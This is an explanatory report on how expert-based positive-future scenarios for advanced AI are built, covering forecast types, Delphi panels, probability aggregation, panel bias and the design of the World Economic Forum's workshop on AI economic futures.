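# Positive-future scenarios for advanced AI: how expert reports are built and what futures they describe

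## What a positive-future report is and what it is for

A positive-future report draws on expert judgement to describe one or more futures in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) turns out well for people. An early example is the World Economic Forum's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2021), a study of where people might find income and purpose once machines do most work. The project began from a gap in the debate. Computer scientist Stuart Russell and economist Daniel Susskind, who both contributed to the report, wrote in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (2021) that there was no agreed future to aim for, "perhaps because there is hardly any conversation about what might be desirable".

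In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell and Bouée (2020) argued that much had been written about the painful transition to advanced AI and much less about a destination worth the trouble. This gap mattered to them because their project assumed that AI systems will eventually manage the great majority of what people now call work. They compared even the prosperous version of that world to life on a cruise ship, where the passengers live well and hardly anyone has a useful role. Since then, a think tank, a non-profit, a government office and a group of forecasters have published their own scenarios, with different methods and purposes.

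### AGI and superintelligence

Two terms recur in these reports. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task.

Definitions of AGI differ. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers from the Government Office for Science, defines it in its glossary as "human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks". RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Large surveys of AI researchers use a stricter standard and ask about machines that outperform people at every task. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher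 and Whittlestone, 2019) objects to all such terms because AI could change society drastically without ever resembling a human mind, and prefers "transformative AI". *AI Scenarios 2030* similarly advises readers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, because the large effects may come before it.

In March 2024, the best AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026, they did as well on tasks that take a person 12 hours. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They do not yet match the full range of human abilities, so they are not AGI as defined above.

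### Work in 2040, described in three ways

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, with a probability or a range. The largest recent survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss at length, produced median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are seven and 76 years after 2040. The second is much later partly because full automation also requires employers to use the machines.

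Both dates are uncertain. The same questions had yielded 2060 and 2164 only a year earlier, and rewording a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. The survey is also from 2023, which is old for this field. One advantage of forecasts over the other ways of writing about 2040 is that people can eventually score them for accuracy.

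An exploratory scenario starts from present forces and traces where they could lead. The British scenarios run to 2030, and each closes with an outlook to 2040. In "Transformation Economy", from 2029 onwards firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. During the 2030s displaced workers move into care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, and large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and the economy grows by up to a third over the decade, but the customs and laws protecting human jobs may not last.

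The Government Office for Science attaches no likelihood to either story. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, attaches none to its scenarios either. The think tank considered adding probabilities but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it instead of picking the most likely one.

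A normative scenario describes a future its authors want and how people could reach it. One example, moved here to 2040, is "fulfilling jobs", one of the Forum's visions. Machines do the unsafe and boring tasks, and people have more flexible jobs with more human contact. This comes about through stronger labour unions and more workers on company boards. The relevant objections to this scenario are that people would not want it, or that unions and board seats would not bring it about. Even if most economists expected a different future, that would not count against the scenario.

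A detailed story with a hopeful ending can be either a forecast or a normative scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave *AI 2027*, a detailed story of the coming years, a second, more hopeful ending, but they said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that they were recommending nothing. Much of the same team then wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), another detailed story, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. At its launch, the AI Futures Project called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". A normative scenario can still make claims about what is feasible, and the team thinks this one is plausible enough to aim for.

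Some reports fit more than one kind. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, published *AI Pathways*, which describes two futures set in 2035. One relies on "tool AI", powerful systems that people keep under control, with limited ability to pursue goals on their own. The other follows "d/acc", a programme of speeding up defensive, decentralised and democratic technologies ahead of others. The Foresight Institute chose these two because people often mention such directions but rarely explore them in detail. It offered both as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. But it also hoped to help readers reflect on the normative question of which paths might be worth pursuing.

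### What "consensus" can mean

Readers often want to know what the experts agreed on. In these reports agreement can take three forms, and they support very different claims.

The strongest is a conclusion shared by the members of a panel. The Forum's participants disagreed about whether the end of traditional work would be good, but Russell and Susskind concluded that either answer calls for radically redirecting education and science, to prepare people for lives without jobs or for jobs that depend on being good with other people. Shared conclusions depend on the question, though. Nearly every expert whom the Foresight Institute interviewed for the tool AI scenario preferred that kind of future, at least for the near term. This surprised a commenter on the launch post, who had run a survey on the forum where it was posted and found that one of 39 respondents voted to ban AI agents. A project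 member replied that the experts mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to locking it in forever.

A median is weaker evidence of agreement, because it is only the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and it exists however divided the panel is. If half the respondents expect a change in the 2030s and half expect it in the next century, the median can fall in a decade when no respondent expects it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. They would prefer reports to explain whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values than to give another central figure.

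Experts can also agree only on a list of options. When the British government built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, experts voted on a shortlist of 13 and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. A vote for a scenario meant that the expert thought officials should consider it, not that the expert thought it was likely or good.

Hopeful reports with large panels mostly end up with a list of this kind, and the Forum's dispute about work shows why. One camp welcomed a life free of traditional jobs and usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The other regarded such an income as an admission of failure, because it implies that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. These positions have no midpoint, so the published set includes both a future in which society decides against excessive automation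 and taxes it where necessary, and one in which people need to work less and find their well-being in unpaid activity. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022), a summary of the Forum's report, lists a main challenge for each of the six visions. For the workless one, the challenge is roughly the objection its opponents would raise, that many people may find such a life meaningless. Russell and Susskind themselves call none of the six "unambiguously achievable or desirable".

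The Centre for Future Generations developed its think-tank scenarios in a similar way. It had assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff more plausible, and it kept both endings. *AI 2040* could present a single path because its six authors come from one circle of forecasters. By contrast, the contributors credited in *AI Pathways* do not necessarily endorse its scenarios.

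### The uses that makers claim

The first claim is that a vision gives policy a target. Russell and Bouée thought that focusing on a positive destination was key to steering towards it, and wanted participants to work out what a long-term vision implies for decisions today. The British guidance sets out a procedure for this, called backcasting. Officials describe the AI future they want for 2030, work back to the actions and policies needed to reach it, and separate what the United Kingdom controls from what it can only influence. Backcasting needs one target, or at least outcomes that fit together, so a minister with six rival visions still has to make a political choice between them.

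A set of scenarios can also be used to test policies. Officials consider a proposal in each future and ask where it fails, who gains or loses, and what they would have to change. The Department of Health and Social Care did this with three of the British scenarios to find actions that would work in all three. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and extended the scenarios further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector about whether the scenarios were credible and what they would mean for the health system.

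The Government Office for Science left every British policy response out of the scenarios so that policies could be tested against them. A normative scenario is badly suited to this because it already includes the policy's success. The Office reports regular demand for the scenarios across government, which is evidence that officials find them useful but does not yet show that the tested policies turned out better.

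Thomas Larsen, first author of *AI 2040*, makes a third claim, that a worked-out scenario sets a standard for rival proposals. Many people and institutions, including the White House, have published plans for the arrival of very powerful AI. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly played any of them through in nearly as much depth as his team's, so their trade-offs and contradictions stay hidden. He would like to see many competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. His own plan would start ahead in that contest. His argument still holds, because a plan that names dates and actors gives critics specific claims to dispute, although the detail doesn't make the plan more likely to work.

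Finally, the reports supply material for public debate, which was the Forum's stated aim. The earlier British set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, included findings from a public engagement exercise on how people saw the five futures. The Foresight Institute put milestones from its two pathways on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. The resulting debate may not be about which future is desirable, however. When *AI 2040* appeared, the news outlet Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development, but they rejected the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity and largely left aside the question of what future to aim for instead.

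### The five reports

The table lists the reports in order of publication.

| Report | Published | Maker | Method | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Positive AI Economic Futures* | November 2021 | World Economic Forum | Workshops and interviews, leading to six visions | More than 150 participants |
| *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* | July 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Combinations of nine factors, then expert comments on drafts; five scenarios with two endings each | 20 |
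| *AI Pathways* | August 2025 | Foresight Institute | Interviews and comments on drafts; two futures | 26, of whom 13 for each future |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | June 2026 | Government Office for Science | Combinations of six uncertain factors, workshops and peer review; five scenarios | 16 from outside government, plus officials from 13 government bodies |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | AI Futures Project | One detailed path, informed by expert conversations and tabletop exercises | Six authors, plus the experts they talked to |

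The numbers in the last column are not directly comparable, because the Forum's participants joined workshops or gave interviews, whereas the think tank's 20 experts commented on drafts that its staff had written. Some people also contributed to more than one report, so where two reports agree, both may reflect the same person's views. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, also advised the Centre for Future Generations. The economist Anton Korinek contributed to both *AI Pathways* and the British scenarios, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence contributed to both the British and the think-tank scenarios.

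## Choosing the experts and combining their judgements

### Whom to invite

A panel for a positive-future report has to answer questions of fact, such as whether machines will be able to do most office work by 2040, and questions that are largely about values, such as whether people would enjoy a life without jobs. AI researchers know more than most people about what machines can do, but they have no special authority on what makes a good life. The report's maker therefore needs to decide early what the panel is for.

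Expertise is hard to establish even on factual questions. Sarma and colleagues note that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Forecasters in older studies tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter what year they answered, although the data set behind that finding is small. Some projects therefore add superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually accurately in scored tournaments. Those tournaments mainly used short-range questions, so the same accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2040. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially afterwards.

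The choice of experts matters because groups differ in how optimistic they are about AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters who answer new questions about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and also included members of the public. Some questions were about AI's effects on the United States and its people.

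| Share who expect that AI will... | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| have a positive overall effect over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

If a report's maker consulted only superforecasters, seven out of ten panel members would be hopeful, compared with a minority if the panel came from the public. The gap is 28 percentage points, although all three groups answered the same question in the same month. Hopefulness also depends on the subject. The experts are as gloomy as the public about relationships, so they would probably make a report about science more cheerful than one about friendship and family.

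These figures don't show which group is right. Nobody can ever score an answer such as "somewhat positive" the way they would score a forecast about a date. The experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, or because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work on it. Anyone who claims in a report that a future would be good for ordinary people should therefore ask some of them.

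The number of experts a report needs depends on their task. A panel of 20, the size of the Centre for Future Generations' panel, can find the weak points in a draft. But it is too small to show what share of a profession holds some view, because even a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, and few expert panels are random samples.

### What to ask

Experts who describe a good future can easily mix up what they hope for and what they expect. One way to prevent this is to ask about each separately. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry in two rounds in 2024. The experts gave each statement about the future of AI policy one rating for probability and another for desirability, both on five-point scales.

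The two ratings were often far apart. For example, 86 percent considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28 percent considered it likely. Similarly, 81 percent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86 percent thought this undesirable. Where the ratings differ like this, a hopeful report needs to explain convincingly how the better outcome could come about.

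A weakness of ratings is that experts can approve of everything. When Ojanen and colleagues had the panel rank a list of priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, although most of the experts had rated new ways for citizens to participate as desirable and several had stressed their importance in written comments. The researchers suspect it ranked low because the experts doubted its feasibility. However, respondents found the rankings hard to fill in because they considered many of the options equally important, and the researchers used only ratings in the second round. Ranking just three or four items might be a reasonable compromise.

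The choice of questions also limits what a panel's answers can show. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks for probability and severity in late 2025. It also covers who is most vulnerable to these risks and who is most responsible for dealing with them. The answers help to set priorities among dangers, but they cannot show whether the experts are hopeful overall, because the list contained no benefits.

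### The Delphi method, round by round

That study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey, Nicholas Rescher and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it during the Cold War. According to *AI-Delphi* (Nóbrega, Martinez and colleagues, 2025), the method's inventors disliked ordinary meetings because persuasive speakers can mislead the others, people are reluctant to give up an opinion they have stated in public, and people go along with the majority. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds.

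Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the method to decide what researchers in AI forecasting should work on, and their study shows the usual steps:

1. They invited 32 people with experience in economics, technological forecasting, AI forecasting or scenario work, and 15 agreed to take part.
2. In the first round, the participants answered four open questions, such as which questions and which methods researchers should put first. Answers could be of any length.
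3. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent the summary back for comment.
4. In the second round, 12 of the 15 rated every item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

Facilitators can also influence the ratings through the order in which they present the items. In this study, they ordered the themes by how much they thought the participants cared about them, and the participants rated the items in that order. This may have raised the ratings of items near the top. Facilitators can avoid this problem by shuffling the items for each participant.

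When the answers are numbers, participants typically see their own earlier answer next to the group's average or median. *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set*, a paper on the method's use in health research, describes feedback that also shows the answers of each type of participant separately, so that patients, for example, can see where they differ from doctors. In a report on the future of work, the types could be economists, AI developers and trade unionists. After seeing the feedback, everyone may revise their answers.

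The rounds continue for a fixed number or until the panel reaches consensus, which researchers define in different ways. Nóbrega and colleagues define it as stability, meaning that answers hardly change between rounds, even if a minority still disagrees. Others set a threshold, such as 80 percent agreement. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a pilot study from pathology, cites a review which found that most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, although the majority reported reaching it. Setting the criterion before the first round avoids this problem.

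Even a fixed threshold can mislead. Ojanen and colleagues counted it as high consensus when at least 80 percent of the answers fell on two neighbouring points of the five-point scale. Their panel reached high consensus, at 82 percent, on whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons within a few years. But half of that 82 percent had answered "unlikely" and the other half had chosen the neutral middle. The lowest threshold, 60 percent, is not very demanding either, since answers spread evenly over all five points would put 40 percent on any two neighbours.

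### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for questions without a correct answer. Its organisers look for the full range of positions and the reasons behind them, rather than consensus, so they invite people who are likely to disagree. This suits positive-future reports, since most of those with large panels end in a list of options.

The European survey was a policy Delphi, but its organisers changed the standard procedure in several ways. They added a comment box to every question. After the first round they shared only general findings, because they didn't want to push anyone towards the group's view, and they used the second round for more concrete policy options. They also let new experts join halfway. Because of these changes, nobody could tell whether the experts had changed their minds. Participants didn't know who else was taking part, but the survey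 wasn't completely anonymous because the researchers had to identify those who answered both rounds.

The experts gave similar numerical ratings of the risks of AI, but their written comments showed that some worried about harm to society in the near and medium term and others about threats to human survival. They also disagreed about the purpose of law. One respondent argued that AI spreads faster than slow, consultative democracies can understand it. Another said that the claim that regulation lags behind technology is old and not always true, because laws express values to which new technologies have to adapt. More research could narrow the disagreement about speed, but not the one about the purpose of law.

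### The record on AI, and newer versions

*The future of artificial intelligence* (Alon, Haidar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024. Ojanen and colleagues cite this review when they point out that few such studies deal with AI governance. Most concern a single sector, such as health care, education or manufacturing, and those on ethics tend to stay with abstract principles. Someone writing a scenario about a whole society in 2040 can therefore use the Delphi method but will find few results to build on.

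Rounds take time, and participants drop out while they wait. In 2006, Gordon and Pease introduced the real-time Delphi, which has no rounds. Participants log in whenever they like, see the group's current answers and can change their own. *Forecasting the future of smart hospitals*, a study with 23 statements about the future, used this format to reduce the risk of losing people after one or two rounds. A drawback, according to *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis*, is that participants see only the answers of those who came before them. The first few people can therefore shape what everyone else sees. Reminders to come back and look again help only if people follow them.

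Calleo and Pilla (2025) added AI to the real-time format in their Real-Time AI Delphi. Other researchers have used language models as panel members, alone or alongside people. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* summarises earlier experiments and reports that panels with AI help can reach agreement faster. But slowness was never the main difficulty with consensus, and quick agreement may only mean that the models were good at finding compromises.

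Nóbrega and colleagues used ChatGPT instead of human experts. They had it answer a questionnaire on the future of work in the role of well-known people, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, the economist Thomas Piketty and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. One of the people it imitated checked the answers and agreed with 85 percent of them. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because it comes from a single person. People can also agree with a plausible answer that they wouldn't have given unprompted. And ten personas from one model share that model's errors, so they can't be treated as ten independent experts. Report makers can use simulated panels to try out a questionnaire, but shouldn't count them as experts in the published report.

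### Combining probabilities

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that most people in rich countries will work three days a week or less by 2040, and their answers are 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 percent. There are three common ways to combine these estimates.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of experts: 165 / 5 = 33 percent.

The median is the middle answer, 20 percent.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 1/19, 1/9, 1/4, 2/3 and 9. Multiplying the five odds gives 1/114, and the fifth root of that is about 0.39. Converting this back into a probability gives 0.39 / 1.39, or about 28 percent.

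The same five answers can therefore appear in a report as "one in five" or "one in three". The table shows how each rule's result changes if one expert gives a different answer. Its last column shows the results of a second round, explained below.

| Rule | Original answers | Highest answer is 99 instead of 90 | Lowest answer is 0 instead of 5 | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 35% | 32% | 26.5% |
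| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 28% | 39% | 0% | 24% |

The mean is the right rule if one expert has the correct probability and nobody knows which one. The median protects against a careless or tactical extreme answer, but it also ignores an extreme answer from someone who knows something important.

The geometric mean of odds gives strong confidence more weight. A step from 90 to 99 percent counts as large because the odds rise from 9 to 99. The rule also handles shared news consistently. If a new law doubles every expert's odds, the combined odds double too, whereas the odds implied by the mean rise by only about half. However, a single answer of 0 percent makes the combined result zero, so organisers who use this rule should not accept answers of 0 or 100 percent. Makers should choose the rule before they see the answers, because they may otherwise be tempted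 to pick the one that suits their story.

Now suppose the organisers tell the experts the median and each expert moves halfway towards it. The new answers are 12.5, 15, 20, 30 and 55 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 85 percentage points to 42.5, and in a report this would look like growing agreement.

A standard score for accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The mean's score worsens from 0.45 to 0.54 if the three-day week arrives, and improves from 0.11 to 0.07 if it doesn't. The median's score stays the same in either case. The experts learned nothing about working hours between the rounds, so the narrower spread is no reason to trust the result more.

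This is conformity, and anonymity doesn't remove it, because people can also follow a number. The expert who said 90 percent may have known of a reform that several governments were preparing. If so, the other four should have moved towards 90, but they could do so only if they had heard the reason. Organisers should collect reasons from the people with the highest and lowest answers and pass them on before anyone revises. If a published report says that opinions converged but gives no argument that changed anyone's mind, conformity is a likely explanation.

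### Reporting dissent

A single combined figure can hide disagreement among the experts. In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent.

The simplest remedy is to show how the experts' answers were distributed. With five experts, a report can print all five answers. With several hundred, it can give the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. Similarly, a report that presents a scenario can let a dissenter write a paragraph on what is wrong with the story.

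### Expert groups, canvasses and repeated surveys

Many organisations gather expert opinion without a Delphi. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* draws on this group and on published research, and lists ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity and better forecasting. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, concentration of power, and greater inequality. The policies include clearer rules on liability and "red lines" that AI must not cross.

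Such a list is a good checklist for scenario writers. It makes it easy to spot, for example, that a hopeful story about 2040 includes faster science but leaves out who controls the AI systems. But listing ten benefits and ten risks also gives an impression of balance. The items may differ greatly in size and likelihood, so equal numbers don't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A list also leaves out how its items affect each other. Higher productivity, for instance, could well come with greater inequality.

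A canvass puts broad questions to many people and invites them to write at length. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), a 378-page report from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina, draws on answers from 386 experts about how people can cope with AI. More than 160 of them wrote essays. Eighty-two percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's key systems within ten years, and 56 percent thought that once AI is much more advanced, it would influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

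Essays preserve the arguments, conditions and unusual individual ideas that a rating scale loses, and these are often the most valuable material for a scenario writer. The percentages are less useful because they describe only the people who chose to answer. Their presentation also affects how readers interpret them. The summary labels its finding on resilience "resilience worries" because 45 percent of respondents thought that people would be only a little resilient or not at all. But about half thought that people would be somewhat to very resilient, so the same answers could have supported a hopeful headline.

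LEAP, by contrast, is designed to measure change. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its organisers asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that rates technologies by the size of their effects, good or bad. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared only the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

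Because these are the same people, the rise can't come from a change in membership. Most participants changed their answers only modestly. About 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. Two surveys of different people could have produced the same averages, but they wouldn't have shown that individuals moved in both directions. The main limitation for a scenario writer is that panel members answer the organisers' questions and rarely propose a future the organisers hadn't thought of.

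### Who answers, who leaves and who profits

People who agree to join an expert panel may differ from those who refuse. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. The organisers of the European policy Delphi invited 203 experts, and 29 (14 percent) answered at least one round. Only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

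This panel firmly rejected industry self-regulation and ranked the danger of stifling innovation last among the emerging issues. Ojanen and colleagues say the lack of industry respondents may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think this affects their main finding less, that enforcement matters more than the technical drafting of laws, because companies also want legal certainty. That is plausible, but a panel with so few company employees can't confirm it. Readers can assess this possible bias only because the researchers published the number of invitations and the make-up of the panel. Reports that give only the number of participants call for more caution.

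Drop-out causes a similar problem between rounds. Of the 22 people in the first European round, 12 came back, and seven newcomers joined them. The organisers compared the newcomers' ratings with those of the returning experts and found no systematic difference. This is reassuring about the newcomers but gives little information about the ten who left. A better test would compare the first-round answers of those who left and those who stayed. If the pessimists left, the panel will look more hopeful in the second round even if nobody has changed their mind. LEAP avoids mistaking drop-out for a change of opinion by following the same individuals, though it can't show what the missing people would have said.

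Answers also depend on how questions are worded, as the large survey of AI researchers showed. A small project can measure this effect by giving each half of its panel a different wording. Either way, it should print the exact questions.

Finally, some experts stand to gain from what the report says. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with a stake in AI companies may want to influence public expectations about AI, and could do so by trading in prediction markets where few others bet on distant events. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. But excluding industry from the panel would remove some of the people who know most about current systems. It is more practical to disclose the panel members' employers and financial interests and to show the results with and without company employees. This works only if each group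 has enough people, so the report's maker has to plan for it when inviting experts.

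## Running a workshop that must end in good futures

For *Positive AI Economic Futures*, experts met online and invented futures together rather than rating statements or estimating probabilities. The organisers had decided beforehand that these futures would be good.

### How the project came about

Russell and Bouée launched the project in April 2020 as members of the Forum's Global AI Council, a group of leaders from government, business, civil society and universities. Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bouée was a senior adviser at the consultancy Roland Berger. Both organisations became partners in the report. Russell ran the first online workshop with Caroline Jeanmaire, the Center's director of strategic research. The aim, according to the Center's announcement, *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize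 Virtual Workshop*, was to produce policy recommendations that could lead to future prosperity.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a grant of up to $50,000 for a workshop in the series as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

Workshop participants explored what a positive AI future could look like, what economic arrangements it would need, and what challenges people would have to overcome to reach it, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, where Jeanmaire later became a doctoral student. Interviews with 14 leading economists followed. If these were the only interviews, more than 90% of the project's 150-plus participants contributed through workshops.

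The economists included Daron Acemoglu and Anna Salomons, and the science-fiction authors included Madeline Ashby and Ken Liu. Novelists have practice in working out what a changed world would be like for particular people, which economists rarely need to do. This is a better reason to invite them than science fiction's record of prediction. Russell and Bouée invited them partly because they thought the genre had predicted technology with "astounding accuracy", but people remember the predictions that came true and forget the rest.

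Alongside the workshops, the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, organised a short-film contest about the future economy. Its outcome is unclear. In *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the foundation announced a $3.5 million science-fiction film competition and described it as the first time it had applied its prize model to storytelling. Russell and Susskind led the written report, which appeared on 22 November 2021.

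### The premise and the survey behind it

The project's premise was that AI will eventually be able to do most work, including all routine physical and mental labour. Giving everyone the same premise saves time, because economists and computer scientists could otherwise easily spend the whole day arguing about whether such machines are possible.

However, "eventually" leaves the date open, so two groups can seem to disagree about what a good future is when they are picturing different decades. A group picturing 2035 has to deal with today's workers, mortgages and pension promises, which a group picturing 2090 can ignore.

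The Forum had a forecast date available. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace and colleagues asked the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, 352 of them (21 percent) answered, and their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

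That figure is only an even chance, but Catenacci, summarising the Forum's report, wrote that this level of machine intelligence "is expected" within the next few decades.

Expert timelines have shortened since then, though not steadily. The table shows five surveys. The earliest, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), surveyed four groups of experts. The third is *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022).

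| Survey | Asked in | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | About 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | Every or almost every task that people do now | 2060 |
| Largest recent survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Every task, better than people | 2047 |
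| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional tasks, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

When the Forum's project began, researchers' forecasts showed no sign of change. The 2019 survey gave almost the same date as the 2016 survey. The combined estimate of a small group who answered both had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although this could be chance.

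The large drop, from 2060 to 2047, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out in the same interval. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, includes the Forum's report in its readings but warns that the report predates ChatGPT, which seems to have shifted expert predictions.

Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the date by which such machines had an even chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 (45 years away) to 2047 (24 years away). The 2023 survey also gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2027, which the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* uses to argue that they may come soon.

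The newest figure comes from a different question, so it is not necessarily the step back it appears to be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work, but AI must still outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance of this before 2100. The 2050 date assumes that it happens before 2100, so the date with an even chance overall is somewhat later.

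These experts may also be too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

Shorter timelines make some of the Forum's proposals harder to carry out. Russell and Susskind want radical changes in education, for example. A child who was five when their report came out would be 45 in 2061 but only 31 in 2047. If the earlier date is right, most workers in 2047 will have left school before any reform could take effect. A workshop held today should therefore tell participants what year their scenario is set in, as well as its premise.

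### Three difficulties for the designers

The best-documented part of the project is an online workshop for about 90 people. In late 2020, the organisers asked Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, and the game designer Randy Lubin to prepare it. According to the Association of Professional Futurists' *Codesigning Foresight Games*, Lubin runs a consultancy whose games help organisations explore the future. He and Masnick had already held a one-day session on the future of work and given the resulting scenarios to science-fiction writers, who turned them into 14 stories. This time they had two weeks to prepare, and the invitations had already gone out.

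Masnick explains the design in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* and lists three difficulties. One was that the workshop had to run on Zoom, so the groups needed instructions they could follow in separate breakout rooms, where the designers could not easily see how they were doing.

Another difficulty was that scenario planning is normally exploratory. If the organisers fix the ending, participants may only look for reasons to believe in it, and the surprises that make the exercise worthwhile disappear.

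The third difficulty was that good futures can be boring. Stories need conflict, and a world without problems offers little of it. This mattered because the organisers wanted to use the scenarios in the film competition. Dullness is also a warning sign in a policy report. If nothing in an imagined society can go wrong, the scenario probably leaves out the people who would lose from it or try to change it.

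Masnick and Lubin responded by starting with broad questions and making each exercise narrower than the last. They required the future to be good but let each group decide what was good about it. They also included difficulties in several exercises.

### The workshop, exercise by exercise

Participants worked in small groups, each with slides that contained instructions, a completed example and a blank template. Facilitators guided the discussions, and Masnick watched the slides fill up so that the organisers could send help to any group that seemed stuck.

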